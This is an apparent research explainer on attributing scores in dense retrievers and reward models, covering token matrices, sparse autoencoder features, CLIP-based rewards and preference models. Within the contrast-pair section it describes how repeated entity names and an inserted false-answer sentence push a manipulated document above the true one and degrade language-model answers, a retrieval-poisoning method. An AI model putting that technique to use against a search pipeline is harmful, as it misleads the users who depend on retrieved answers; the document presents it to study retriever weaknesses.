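The score is 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6, and the other six cells don't affect it. Because the score is a sum over query tokens, the difference between two documents' scores can also be split by query token, without gradients, reference inputs or integration steps.

Keeping a vector per token also preserves details that a single embedding loses. *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports results on LIMIT, a benchmark of simple queries designed to expose the limits of single embeddings. GTE-ModernColBERT, a recent late-interaction model, found 84 percent of the relevant documents in its top ten results, compared with 2 percent for Contriever, an older retriever with one embedding per document. Late interaction takes more storage because the system has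 to keep a vector for every token of every document.

The visible alignment shows exactly how the model adds up its score, but not which input words mattered. Opitz and colleagues warn that aligning token vectors is not the same as aligning the input tokens, because each vector already contains information from its context. In the example, "units" matches "dose" partly because "inject" and "insulin" are nearby. In a document about storage units, the same word would probably match much more weakly. The table attributes the whole 0.7 to "units" and none of it to the words that gave it this meaning.

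Integrated Jacobians can divide the 0.7 among the input words of both texts, because the dot product of two token vectors is the score of a small dual encoder. But this explains only the match the model made. If someone deletes a word, the best match for "dose" may then be elsewhere in the document, and an attribution that holds the original match fixed would not predict the new score.

### Pairs of documents that differ in one respect

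A more direct way to learn what decides a ranking is to write two documents that differ in one respect and see which scores higher. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, did this with Re-DocRED, a dataset that links facts to the Wikipedia sentences that state them. A fact such as "Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich" becomes the query "Where was Albert Einstein educated?" Because the dataset marks the sentence with the answer, the researchers could move or replace that sentence, or shorten the text around it. They tested six retrievers, with 250 queries per test.

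One test measured whether the answer itself raises a document's score. In each pair, both documents began with a sentence about the entity in the query, but only one of these sentences contained the answer. The two Dragon models most consistently scored the document with the answer higher. The original Contriever, trained without labelled queries, scored it lower on average.

In four other tests both documents contained the answer, so a good retriever would have little reason to separate them. All the models did so consistently:

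| Test | Document with the higher score | Document with the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Position | answer sentence at the start | same sentence at the end |
| Literal match | entity named as in the query | entity named in another form |
| Brevity | answer sentence alone | answer sentence and the rest of the article |
| Repetition | two further sentences that name the entity | two further sentences that do not |

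Fayyaz and colleagues report the results as t-statistics, which divide the average score gap by its standard error. With 250 pairs, values above 1.97 or below -1.97 are significant at the 5 percent level. A t-statistic grows with the number of pairs, so it measures how consistent a gap is, not how large. Dividing it by the square root of 250, about 15.8, gives the average gap in standard deviations. When the query used the short form of a name, Dragon+ scored documents with the same short form higher on average than documents with the long form, with t = 16.62, or 1.05 standard deviations. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the document with the matching form scored higher in about 85 percent of the pairs.

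Position, brevity and literal matches had the strongest effects on ranking, and repetition had a weaker one. In many models, these effects were more consistent than the effect of whether the document contained the answer.

The brevity effect may come from how retrievers compress a text. Suppose a document's embedding is the average of nine sentence vectors of length 1. One points in the query's direction, and the other eight are at right angles to it and to each other. The matching sentence alone would have a dot product of 1 with the query, but the whole document has a dot product of 1/9, or 1/3 if the model rescales the average to length 1. An attribution matrix for the plain average would show a weak match for the right sentence and zeros for the other eight, so it would not show that those eight caused the low score.

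Some of these preferences are reasonable. A searcher may well prefer a one-sentence answer over a full article. In one pair from the repetition test, about the birthplace of James Paul Maher, the lower-scoring document calls him only "Maher". The higher-scoring one also gives his full name, which makes it clearer that he is the right person. The preferences do harm when they lead the retriever to rank a document without the answer above one that contains it.

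Fayyaz and colleagues tested this by combining them. One document repeated the entity's name twice and added a sentence that mentioned it without answering the query. The other contained the answer, but between eight sentences from an unrelated article. For the query about who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the first document repeated the title and said that reviews were mixed. The second named the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of a text about a Nigerian town. The document with the answer scored higher in the following share of the 250 pairs:

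| Retriever | Answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.4% |
| Dragon+ | 1.2% |
| COCO-DR | 2.4% |
| ColBERTv2 | 7.6% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 8.0% |

Neither ColBERTv2, which uses late interaction, nor ReasonIR-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for harder queries, solved the problem. Late interaction avoids averaging, but any mention of the title still gives the query's title tokens a near-perfect match, even if the document doesn't answer the question.

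These figures are more informative about deliberate manipulation than about error rates in ordinary search, where few pages contain an answer in the middle of unrelated text. When the researchers added a sentence with a false answer to the repetitive document, the retrievers scored it above the document with the true answer in every case. Language models given this document answered 34 percent worse than with no document.

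### Did attribution find these biases?

Attribution helped suggest the biases, which the contrast pairs then established. Before designing the tests, Fayyaz and colleagues reviewed 60 failed searches and used DecompX, which splits an encoder's output vector into one part per input token. The dot products between the query's parts and the document's parts form a heat map of token pairs, much like the matrices of integrated Jacobians. In one map, "esteban gomez" failed to match "estevao gomes". Other maps had larger values for early or repeated mentions of an entity, and smaller values for the answer than for the entity's name.

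Those maps illustrate the position, literal and repetition effects and the weak influence of the answer. They do not illustrate the brevity effect, because a map of one document cannot show how the score would change if half the text were missing. The study also did not check whether the maps predict which document in a pair will score higher. The evidence therefore supports using attribution to look for possible biases, but not to measure them.

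A natural next step would be to attribute the gap to individual words, since this can be done for the same pairs. In the literal-match test, the gap should come from the row for the entity's name. In the position test, the same words should contribute less when they appear later. If the attributions instead assigned the gap to unrelated words, either the method or the supposed cause would be wrong.

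### Naming the concept behind a match

Token matrices show where two texts match, but the reader has to guess what the match is about, as in the biomedical sentence pairs where an encoder linked "tumor" with "cancer". Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xetrieval* that token-level explanations are too fine-grained to separate the meanings behind a retrieval decision. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers also use to study reward models, offer units of explanation larger than tokens.

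A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds an embedding from a few entries, called features, in a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the embedding x into a much longer list of activations z(x), one per feature, of which only about k are above zero. Its decoder multiplies each active feature's fixed direction wᵢ by its activation and adds up the results. Training minimizes the distance between this sum and x. A language model then names each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

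Apart from the decoder's constant offset, the dot product of a rebuilt query and document is

Σᵢⱼ zᵢ(q) zⱼ(d) (wᵢ · wⱼ)

This is again a matrix of pairs, but of features instead of tokens. The diagonal contains the features the texts share. The other cells are small if the feature directions are nearly at right angles, but there are many of them. With 32 active features in each text, the matrix has 1,024 active cells, and at most 32 belong to shared features. A list of shared features can therefore leave out part of even the rebuilt score.

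A ranking gap is easier to explain with features than with tokens because all documents use the same feature dictionary. Subtracting one document's matrix from the other's, cell by cell, shows which document each concept favours.

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained such a dictionary on the embeddings of SimLM, a retriever for web-search passages. One query was about when a pregnant woman's "womb" rises above the pelvis, while the correct passage used the word "uterus". A keyword search failed on this pair, but both texts activated a feature named "Uterine anatomy and health significance". The researchers also showed people pairs of passages, along with the names and strengths of the active features, and asked which passage the retriever would rank higher. People answered correctly in 90 to 94 percent of cases. This directly tests whether the features explain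 why the retriever ranks one passage above another, though some of the accuracy may come from people reading the passages and judging their relevance.

The rebuilt embeddings lose information, however. Park and colleagues measured this with MRR@10, the average of 1 divided by the correct passage's rank, counting zero if the passage is not in the top ten. MRR@10 was 0.411 with the original embeddings, 0.328 with k = 32 and 0.371 with k = 128. More active features preserve the ranking better but are harder to interpret. In a test where a language model had to find the one passage out of ten that did not activate a feature, accuracy fell from 86 to 76 percent.

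Someone who uses the dictionary only to explain rankings can still search with the original embeddings, so the search results don't change. The drop in MRR@10 then indicates how much of the information that determines the ranking is missing from the named features.

### Do the named features affect the ranking?

A feature can be active in both texts without causing the score, and one way to check is to remove it. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 12,288 features on the embeddings of E5-large. For a query about updated safety guidelines for operators of heavy machinery, they set a feature named "Industrial Safety" to zero. The top result fell to ninth place, and sentences about changes in regulations rose.

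This is a single case, and the altered query embedding came from the decoder, so some of the change could reflect the decoder's errors rather than the missing feature. Feature names can also mislead. A feature named "Ajax" responded to a football club, a warship and a hero of the Trojan War, so it might make a coincidence of spelling look like a shared concept.

Cai and colleagues avoided the decoder's errors by editing the original document embedding. Removing the part that lies along the directions of the shared features lowered the score on average on all seven datasets, and keeping only that part raised it. Features active only in the document had the opposite effects. These tests edited whole sets of features and measured one document's score at a time, so they don't show which named concept puts one document ahead of another.

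The researchers also found that some relevant concepts are hard to recover from a document's embedding. They trained small networks to predict, from that embedding alone, how the retriever would embed a summary of the document, a description of its purpose, and questions it answers. For a query about Marx's theory of profit, an ordinary sparse autoencoder found shared features such as "Detailed explanations of concepts". The new method found the more informative "Surplus value and capitalist profit", but this feature was active only in the predicted embeddings, not in the document's own. The removal test is therefore important because it shows that the explanation method did not just add such features.

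### Searching with the features themselves

Clavié and colleagues went further and used the features as the search vocabulary. They trained sparse autoencoders on the token vectors of three retrievers, with 32,768 features of which 16 are active per token. They then ranked documents with BM25, a classic keyword formula that gives rare terms more weight, limits the effect of repetition and corrects for document length. The only change is that features take the place of words. Averaged over the 15 datasets of BEIR, a standard search benchmark, nDCG@10 (a measure of how well the top ten results are ordered, with 1 as the maximum) changed as follows:

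| Retriever | Original scoring | Features with BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |

The effect on scores depends on the retriever. Contriever improved, Nomic stayed about the same, and the late-interaction model's score fell by 0.047. Clavié and colleagues tuned BM25 for each dataset, so Nomic's small gain is best treated as a tie.

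This method computes each score as a sum over shared features, so the difference between two documents' scores can also be broken down by feature. This fully explains the new search system's rankings, but not the original retriever's.

The features are also less specific than their names may suggest. About a third stand for a particular word, such as "bridge", and a tenth for a narrow idea, such as buying. Most of the rest stand for a broad topic, such as archaeology or software development. A broad topic explains why a document appeared in the results, but seldom why it ranked above another document on the same topic.

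### Embeddings with named parts

Developers can train a model whose embedding has a separate section for each aspect of meaning, rather than interpret the embedding afterwards. The dot product is then the sum of the sections' dot products, so both a document's score and the gap between two documents' scores split by aspect without extra computation. Opitz and colleagues describe S3BERT, which has sections for concepts, negation, quantities and other aspects, plus a remainder for everything else. It gave "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" a similarity of 0.76, with the shared concepts raising the score and the different numbers lowering it. Developers have to choose the aspects in advance, and a section can be interpreted only through its similarity to the same section of another text's embedding.

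Ordinary embeddings are poor at judging whether whole documents are similar in a single aspect, as they are with the sentence pairs discussed earlier. In *The Critical Role of Aspects in Measuring Document Similarity* (2026), embeddings alone had correlations of only 0.14 to 0.24 with similarity in a specified aspect. Extracting the relevant content from each document before comparing it raised the correlations to between 0.58 and 0.59.

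A more readable design assigns a yes/no question, such as "Is the text about health?", to each number in the embedding. Two texts are similar if they share many answers, but a person may have to read many questions to see why. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the questions in levels, with 861 general ones at the second level, 3,462 at the third and 13,914 at the fourth. To explain a match, the method takes the detailed questions answered "yes" for both texts and replaces them with the more general questions above them.

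Retrieval quality rose with the number of questions, but going from the third level to the fourth improved it only slightly and sharply increased the number of shared answers to read. Oda and colleagues therefore consider the third level the best compromise. Their baseline was an earlier question-based method, so this comparison does not show how much retrieval quality is lost relative to ordinary embeddings. Opitz and colleagues say that question-based embeddings do not yet seem to match ordinary ones.

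One of the study's examples pairs the query "what level is blood pressure too low" with a passage that mentions readings of 90/60. Both texts get a "yes" when the model is asked whether they concern health and whether they explain something. When the question is whether the text mentions commonly accepted blood pressure thresholds, the model's answer is "yes" for the passage but "no" for the query, even though the searcher wants a threshold. Nearly every other passage about blood pressure would share the two general answers, so they cancel out in the difference between two passages' scores and can't explain why this passage ranked first.

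## Which reward models compare two inputs, and what does an interaction mean in them?

Some reward models score an AI system's outputs by comparing two embeddings, as a retriever does, so interaction attribution applies to them directly. The most common kind of reward model instead takes a prompt and one response together and returns a single number. A rarer kind embeds two responses separately and predicts which one people would prefer.

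| Form | Score | Meaning of the symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity reward | t · v | t embeds a text, v an image or another text |
| Scalar reward model | w · h | w is a learned constant, h embeds the prompt and one response together |
| Bilinear preference model | v₁ · M v₂ | v₁ and v₂ embed two responses, M is a matrix that combines them |

All three formulas contain a dot product, which makes these models look more alike than they are.

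### Similarity rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using a reward for its actions. Writing a formula for the reward is hard when the goal is, for example, a pose. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) computed the reward with CLIP instead. At each step, they rendered the simulated world as an image and took the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of a sentence describing the goal, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", as the reward.

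From this reward alone, a simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses, including kneeling and the splits. It held each of these five for at least half the time in all 100 test runs. It succeeded at putting its hands on its hips in 64 percent of runs, but never succeeded at crossing its arms or standing on one leg.

This reward is the score of a dual encoder, so integrated Jacobians can divide it among pairs of a word and an image patch. For the failed poses, the matrix could show whether CLIP connected the words for the pose with the robot's limbs or with something else in the picture. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses integrated Jacobians on CLIP models to predict what people look at in a scene.

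Rocamonde and colleagues also tried a variant with a second sentence for the neutral state, "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal, the neutral sentence and the image, all of length 1. The variant moves s toward the line through b and g before measuring its distance from g. If it moves s all the way to the line, the reward becomes

1 − ½ [(s − g) · u]², with u = (g − b) / ‖g − b‖

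Because of the square, the reward is no longer a dot product of two embeddings, so the attribution formula does not apply to it. The formula does apply to s · (g − b), which is the difference between two ordinary similarity scores and the only part of the reward that depends on the image.

Similarity rewards are still in use. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), on autonomous driving, describes the cosine between a camera image and a language goal as the usual form of reward from vision-language models. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) computes such a reward at every step with the original CLIP. In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model writes code for a drawing, and the reward is the rescaled cosine between the caption and the finished picture. An attribution matrix could link the caption's words to parts of the picture, but not to lines of code, because a separate program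 turns the code into the picture before the cosine is computed.

Both inputs can also be texts. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) rewards a language model for writing explanations whose embeddings are close to that of a reference explanation. Explanations generally had high cosines with one another, so the reward subtracts a second cosine, based on the average embedding of random explanations. This subtraction serves much the same purpose as the reference terms in the mixed difference.

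### Image scorers built on CLIP

Image generators often learn from reward models built from CLIP. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) presents one called PickScore, which multiplies the dot product of a prompt's embedding and an image's embedding by a learned constant. The training data came from a web app where users wrote a prompt and chose the better of two images. Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on more than half a million of these comparisons to give the chosen image the higher score.

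PickScore predicted the users' choices with 70.5 percent accuracy on a test set of 500 comparisons, against 60.8 percent for the original CLIP model. People who had not written the prompts reached 68.0 percent, and random guessing 56.8 percent (the measure gives partial credit for ties). *Precise* (2026) uses PickScore and two similar scorers, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1, to train Stable Diffusion 3.5.

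Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose the more attractive image, sometimes at the expense of the prompt. A dot product can express such a general taste. Suppose m is the average embedding of all prompts and d is one prompt's deviation from it. The score is then proportional to

(m + d) · v = m · v + d · v

The term m · v is a score for the image that doesn't depend on the prompt. If an empty prompt has an embedding close to m, this score is a reference term, so the attribution matrix omits it even if the score determines which image wins.

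*ReCAST* (2026) reports that the image and text embeddings of CLIP-style models lie in separate cones, so their cosines fall in a narrow positive band. Much of a score may therefore be a constant that nearly all image-text pairs share, which is another reason to check the reference terms.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, use the dot product to correct a scorer's biases. They report that HPSv2 favours reddish images and PickScore purple ones, and suspect that such biases come mainly from the image encoder. Their remedy is to score each image against two versions of the prompt, one with a wanted attribute such as realism and one with an unwanted attribute, and to subtract the results:

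v · t₁ − v · t₂ = v · (t₁ − t₂)

The reward subtracts the image's score against one prompt from its score against the other, so anything that contributes equally to both scores cancels. People rated the realism of 38.9 percent of the generated images as excellent after training with this reward, compared with 8.2 percent before training and 5.9 percent after the same training method with an ordinary reward. Some of the gain may come from asking for realism rather than from removing a bias. One can explain the reward by summing each image patch's attributions separately for each prompt and subtracting one total from the other, as with a query word's totals for two documents.

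Other image rewards process the image and caption together, like a cross-encoder, so integrated Jacobians do not apply to them. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compares PickScore with one such reward, which comes from asking a vision-language model whether an image matches a caption, yes or no.

### Scalar reward models do not compare responses

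Language models usually learn from scalar reward models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard design, in which a language model reads the prompt x followed by a response y. The model's final vector, often the one at the last token, serves as an embedding h(x, y) of both. The reward is r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b, where the vector w and the constant b are learned.

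The training data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, together with people's choices between them. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of such choices from 1952, assigns each response a strength of eʳ. The probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ beats y₂) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The training loss is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the preferred response. The difference between the two rewards is the reward margin.

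The training loss compares two responses, but the model scores each one in a separate run, without access to the other. The two therefore cannot interact, as the mixed difference confirms. For a fixed prompt, let m(y₁, y₂) = r(y₁) − r(y₂) be the margin, and let q₁ and q₂ be reference responses. Then

m(y₁, y₂) − m(q₁, y₂) − m(y₁, q₂) + m(q₁, q₂)
= [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] − [r(q₁) − r(y₂)] − [r(y₁) − r(q₂)] + [r(q₁) − r(q₂)] = 0

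Each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the rewards cancel. This follows from the definition of the margin alone, so it holds exactly for every network and every choice of references. A word in one response also has no interaction with a word in the other, because the mixed second derivative of r(y₁) − r(y₂) is zero.

The result doesn't depend on having a single direction w either. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that has no such direction because it combines 19 objectives with weights that depend on the prompt. ArmoRM still gives each response one number, so the same proof applies.

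An explanation of the win probability, however, would report an interaction. Suppose the two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, and both references have a reward of 0. The four win probabilities are:

| | Against the response with reward 1 | Against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Response with reward 2 | σ(1) = 0.731 | σ(2) = 0.881 |
| Reference | σ(−1) = 0.269 | σ(0) = 0.500 |

The mixed difference is 0.731 − 0.269 − 0.881 + 0.500 = 0.081. It comes only from the curvature of the sigmoid σ, which flattens as a win becomes more certain. Raising the first reward from 0 to 2 adds 0.462 to the probability of beating the other response, but only 0.381 to the probability of beating the reference. With both references at −3, the mixed difference would be 0.220, although neither response has changed. Someone who masks words and records win probabilities will therefore find interactions that do not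 exist in the model. Recording the margin instead avoids this.

The vector w contains no words to match, even if one reads w · h as a comparison with an ideal response whose embedding is w. If one treats the model as a dual encoder, its second encoder returns w for every input, including the reference. Subtracting the reference embedding gives w − w = 0, so the mixed difference is zero again. A CLIP reward with a fixed goal also multiplies every image embedding by the same vector, but that vector is the embedding of a sentence. Changing the sentence changes the vector, so one can trace its effect back to individual words.

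### Interactions between prompt and response

The meaningful interactions in a scalar reward model are between the prompt and the response, since a good answer to one question may be a bad answer to another. With a reference prompt x₀, one can measure this for two responses as

[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] − [r(x₀, y₁) − r(x₀, y₂)]

The interaction is the part of the reward margin that depends on the prompt. If the margin is 3 with the real prompt and 2 with an empty one, 1 comes from how well the responses fit the prompt, and the other 2 may come from general qualities such as a polite tone.

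This measure also cancels any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) show in *Poolwise* that adding any function c(x) of the prompt alone to the reward leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, so training on pairs does not determine this part of the score. If one instead scores a single response under two prompts, the difference includes the arbitrary term c(x) − c(x₀).

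The prompt-only part can still contain useful information, for example when filtering a dataset by reward, which compares responses to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated each prompt's average reward from separately generated responses and subtracted it from the scores. This didn't change the ranking within each prompt, but the top-scoring 30 percent of responses were less helpful on average than before, by 0.15 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4 for the three main models trained on pairs. An explanation that covers only interactions would miss the prompt-only part.

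The size of the measured interaction also depends on the reference prompt. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models for mathematics, which learn to predict whether a solution is correct rather than which of two responses people prefer. When one of these models was used to choose the best of 16 solutions to each problem, the average accuracy on four benchmarks was 66.5 percent with the question and 66.1 percent without it. However, changing the numbers in the question altered the rewards more than removing the question did. This is probably because a solution usually repeats the numbers it needs, so the model can do without the question but still detects a contradiction. An empty reference prompt can therefore make the interaction look small even if a wrong prompt would change the reward substantially.

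Integrated Jacobians cannot divide this interaction among pairs of words, because the model encodes the prompt and the response together, like a cross-encoder. Masking still works, but each pair of masked texts needs its own run because embeddings cannot be reused. With 100 masked versions of each text, this takes 10,000 runs, compared with 200 for a dual encoder.

The alternative is to use second derivatives, as in integrated Hessians. Janizek and colleagues applied this method to a classifier of film reviews, which, like a reward model, reads a whole text and returns a score. They found that "painfully", which can sound negative on its own, had a large positive interaction with "funny". In a reward model, the same method could measure interactions between a word in the prompt and a word in the response, but it would still assign part of each joint effect to single words.

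### Preference models that embed both responses

Some preference models compare two responses directly. PairRM, for example, reads the prompt and both responses as one text and predicts the winner. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024) points out that the order of the responses affects such a model's prediction, and that the number of runs grows with the square of the number of responses. Comparing every pair among ten responses takes at least 45 runs. The paper's General Preference Model needs only ten because it embeds each response once.

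This model reads each response together with the prompt and returns a vector v with an even number of entries. The preference score of two responses is

s(y₁, y₂) = v₁ · M v₂

and the probability that y₁ wins is σ(s). The matrix M is skew-symmetric, which means that exchanging its rows and columns reverses its sign. As a result, s(y₂, y₁) = −s(y₁, y₂), and a response always ties with itself. If each vector has two entries, v = (p, c), the score is p₁c₂ − c₁p₂. Setting c to 1 for every response turns this into p₁ − p₂, which is the Bradley-Terry model with p as the reward. Longer vectors add one such term for each further pair of entries, with weights that depend on the prompt.

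Unlike a scalar reward model, this design can represent cyclic preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. With scalar rewards, if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A must also score higher than C. For vectors with two entries and length 1, the bilinear score is the sine of the counterclockwise angle from v₁ to v₂. If A, B and C lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees on a circle, the angles from A to B, B to C, and C to A are all 120 degrees. The sine of 120 degrees is about 0.87, so each response is preferred to the next with a probability of σ(0.87), or about 70 percent.

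Zhang and colleagues tested this on four datasets of constructed cycles. In one, honesty was preferred to truthfulness, truthfulness to helpfulness, and helpfulness to honesty. The General Preference Model predicted 100 percent of the comparisons correctly, and Bradley-Terry models predicted between 50.0 and 62.9 percent. No scalar reward can get more than two of the three comparisons in such a cycle right. The test used new pairings of responses from the training data, so it shows that the model can represent cycles but doesn't measure how common they are in people's preferences. On RewardBench, a benchmark of ordinary response pairs, the General Preference Model scored 7.4 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model when both had 2 billion parameters, but only 1.3 points higher when both had 8 billion.

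### What an interaction between two responses measures

Integrated Jacobians need only one change for these models. Written out, the preference score is a sum over all entries k and l of the two embeddings, each term multiplied by Mₖₗ. For a fixed prompt, M is constant, so each double integral still splits into one integral per response. The attribution matrix is

Aᵢⱼ = (aᵢ − rᵢ) · (Σₖₗ Jᵃₖᵢ Mₖₗ Jᵇₗⱼ) · (bⱼ − r′ⱼ)

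This is the formula Moeller and colleagues derived for dual encoders, with M placed between the two integrated Jacobians. It reduces to their original formula when M is the identity matrix. The extension follows from the definitions, not from an experiment. The prompt has to stay fixed because it affects the weights in M as well as both embeddings.

The cells mean something different in a bilinear preference model than in a similarity model. A positive cell means that a word in the first response counts in that response's favour, given a word in the second. When a preference model compares a text with itself, each token paired with itself contributes zero and all other cells cancel in pairs, whereas in a similarity model the matching words make the score high.

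The sum of the cells has a simple interpretation if both sides use the same reference response q. Because s reverses its sign when the responses trade places, and s(q, q) is zero, the mixed difference becomes

s(y₁, y₂) − s(q, y₂) − s(y₁, q) + s(q, q) = s(y₁, y₂) + s(y₂, q) + s(q, y₁)

The right-hand side adds up the three comparisons around the triangle of y₁, y₂ and q. With scalar rewards, the comparisons are margins that sum to zero. In the cycle of A, B and C, with C as the reference, they add up to 3 × 0.87, or about 2.6. The total interaction between two responses therefore measures how far the three comparisons depart from anything scalar rewards could produce. It can be nonzero without a cycle, for instance if y₁ beats y₂ and y₂ beats q, but y₁ beats q by less than those two scores combined.

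*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) addresses a closely related question, which is when a Bradley-Terry model can represent a set of preferences. If the sum is zero for every pair of responses, the reward r(y) = s(y, q) reproduces all the comparisons. In a model with mostly consistent preferences, the attribution matrix may therefore sum to nearly zero even when one response wins clearly. The reference terms, which show how each response compares with q, then explain the win.

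In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) build this division into the model. Under their assumptions, any skew-symmetric preference score is the sum of a scalar margin and a cyclic part that averages to zero over all opponents. They also prove that, for any embedding size, the General Preference Model cannot represent a response that beats every member of certain cycles. In two dimensions, this is because a response beats only those that lie within the next 180 degrees counterclockwise, and vectors within such a half circle cannot form a cycle. They therefore add a scalar reward to the bilinear score. The mixed difference removes the scalar reward exactly, so the attribution matrix for the combined model explains only the bilinear part.

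CLIP-based rewards, and others that compare two embeddings by cosine or dot product, therefore rely on similarity. Bilinear preference models do so only in a modified sense, because they combine the embeddings of two responses to determine which is better, not how alike they are. Scalar reward models do not rely on similarity, so an explanation has to start from the score of a single response or the margin between two such scores.

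## What drives the scores of reward models?

A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so explaining the model means finding out what raises or lowers the score of a single response. Some studies are observational and split a score into parts or look for patterns in the model's internal values. Others intervene by changing the response, the prompt or a part of the network and recording how the score changes. The two kinds of evidence can conflict, even for the same model and the same response.

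### Which parts of the network produce the score

A transformer builds its final vector by addition. The vector of the last token starts as a lookup value, h₀. In each layer, an attention sublayer and an MLP (a small network that processes each token's vector separately) add their outputs to this running total. The final total is the embedding h from which the model computes the reward, w · h + b, so the reward is a sum too:

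r = w · h₀ + Σₗ (w · attentionₗ + w · MLPₗ) + b

Nadaf used this formula, with the final rescaling of the total folded into w, to split the rewards of two open models with 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 and ArmoRM. Each has 64 sublayers, two in each of its 32 layers. Nadaf tested them on about 695 pairs of responses from RewardBench. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of three categories (helpfulness, safety and correctness). In Skywork, the MLPs in the layers just before the last one were in the top ten almost as often.

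The dot product of w with the running total after each layer shows when the model forms its preference. In Skywork, the gap between the two responses reached half its final size about 90 percent of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, the gap reached the halfway point earlier, between 64 and 78 percent of the way through, and the timing varied more from pair to pair.

These measurements only observe the network. To intervene, Nadaf used activation patching. This method replaces one sublayer's output for the preferred response with the same sublayer's output for the other response, runs the rest of the network and records the change in reward. If large contributions marked the important sublayers, both methods would rank the 64 sublayers in a similar order. The rank correlations between the two were:

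| Response pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest contribution, at 5.60, but swapping the outputs of the late MLPs barely changed the reward. Swapping the output of the first MLP changed it by 30.31.

Nadaf's explanation is redundancy. Suppose an early sublayer E detects that a response is polite and writes this signal in a direction at right angles to w, so E adds nothing directly to the reward. A later sublayer A reads the signal and adds 3 to the reward. Sublayer B, which comes after A, would add the same 3 if A had not.

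| Sublayer | Contribution to the reward | Drop in reward without it |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 3 |
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |

Attribution puts A first, although the network can do without it, and gives E nothing, although both A and B depend on it.

Backup cannot fully explain the last MLP's small effect, because a backup has to come later in the network than the part it replaces, and only the final rescaling and the dot product with w come after the last MLP. A simpler explanation may be that the last MLP adds nearly the same amount to both responses, so swapping its output makes little difference. Similarly, the word "insulin" in the earlier retrieval example contributed a lot to both documents and so did not explain their order.

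The patching test also covered only one response pair per category. A full set of swaps took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for attribution. Testing 64 sublayers gives many data points about a single pair, but doesn't show whether other pairs behave the same way. The result therefore shows that attribution can be a poor guide to what matters causally in these models, but can't reliably estimate how often this happens.

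Nadaf also intervened on concepts such as "agreement" and "verbosity" by adding their directions to Skywork's running total. Adding one unit of the agreement direction raised the reward by 1.00, and one unit of verbosity raised it by 0.91. For all six concepts tested, the effect was between 2.8 and 3 times the cosine between the concept's direction and w. Simple arithmetic would produce this pattern if Nadaf added the directions close to the output, so the experiment may add little to what the cosines already show.

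### Every possible one-word answer

If responses are short enough, researchers can test all of them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score single-token answers to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested every token in each model's vocabulary, about 256,000 for models based on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those based on Meta's Llama 3. This method varies the response and needs no access to the model's internals.

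Two small models from the same developer gave very different rankings:

| | Based on Gemma 2 | Based on Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | "love", "felicity", "sonder", "wonder", "hope" | "freedom", "love", "life", "connection", "imagination" |
| Among the lowest | words for rape and murder, "Hitler", slurs | fragments of computer code, "homosexuals" |

In the Llama-based model, only a code fragment scored lower than "homosexuals". In the Gemma-based model, "blacks" scored near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in harmful or rejected responses in the training data, so the models learned to give them low scores in every context. The search cannot test this explanation because it only identifies which tokens score low.

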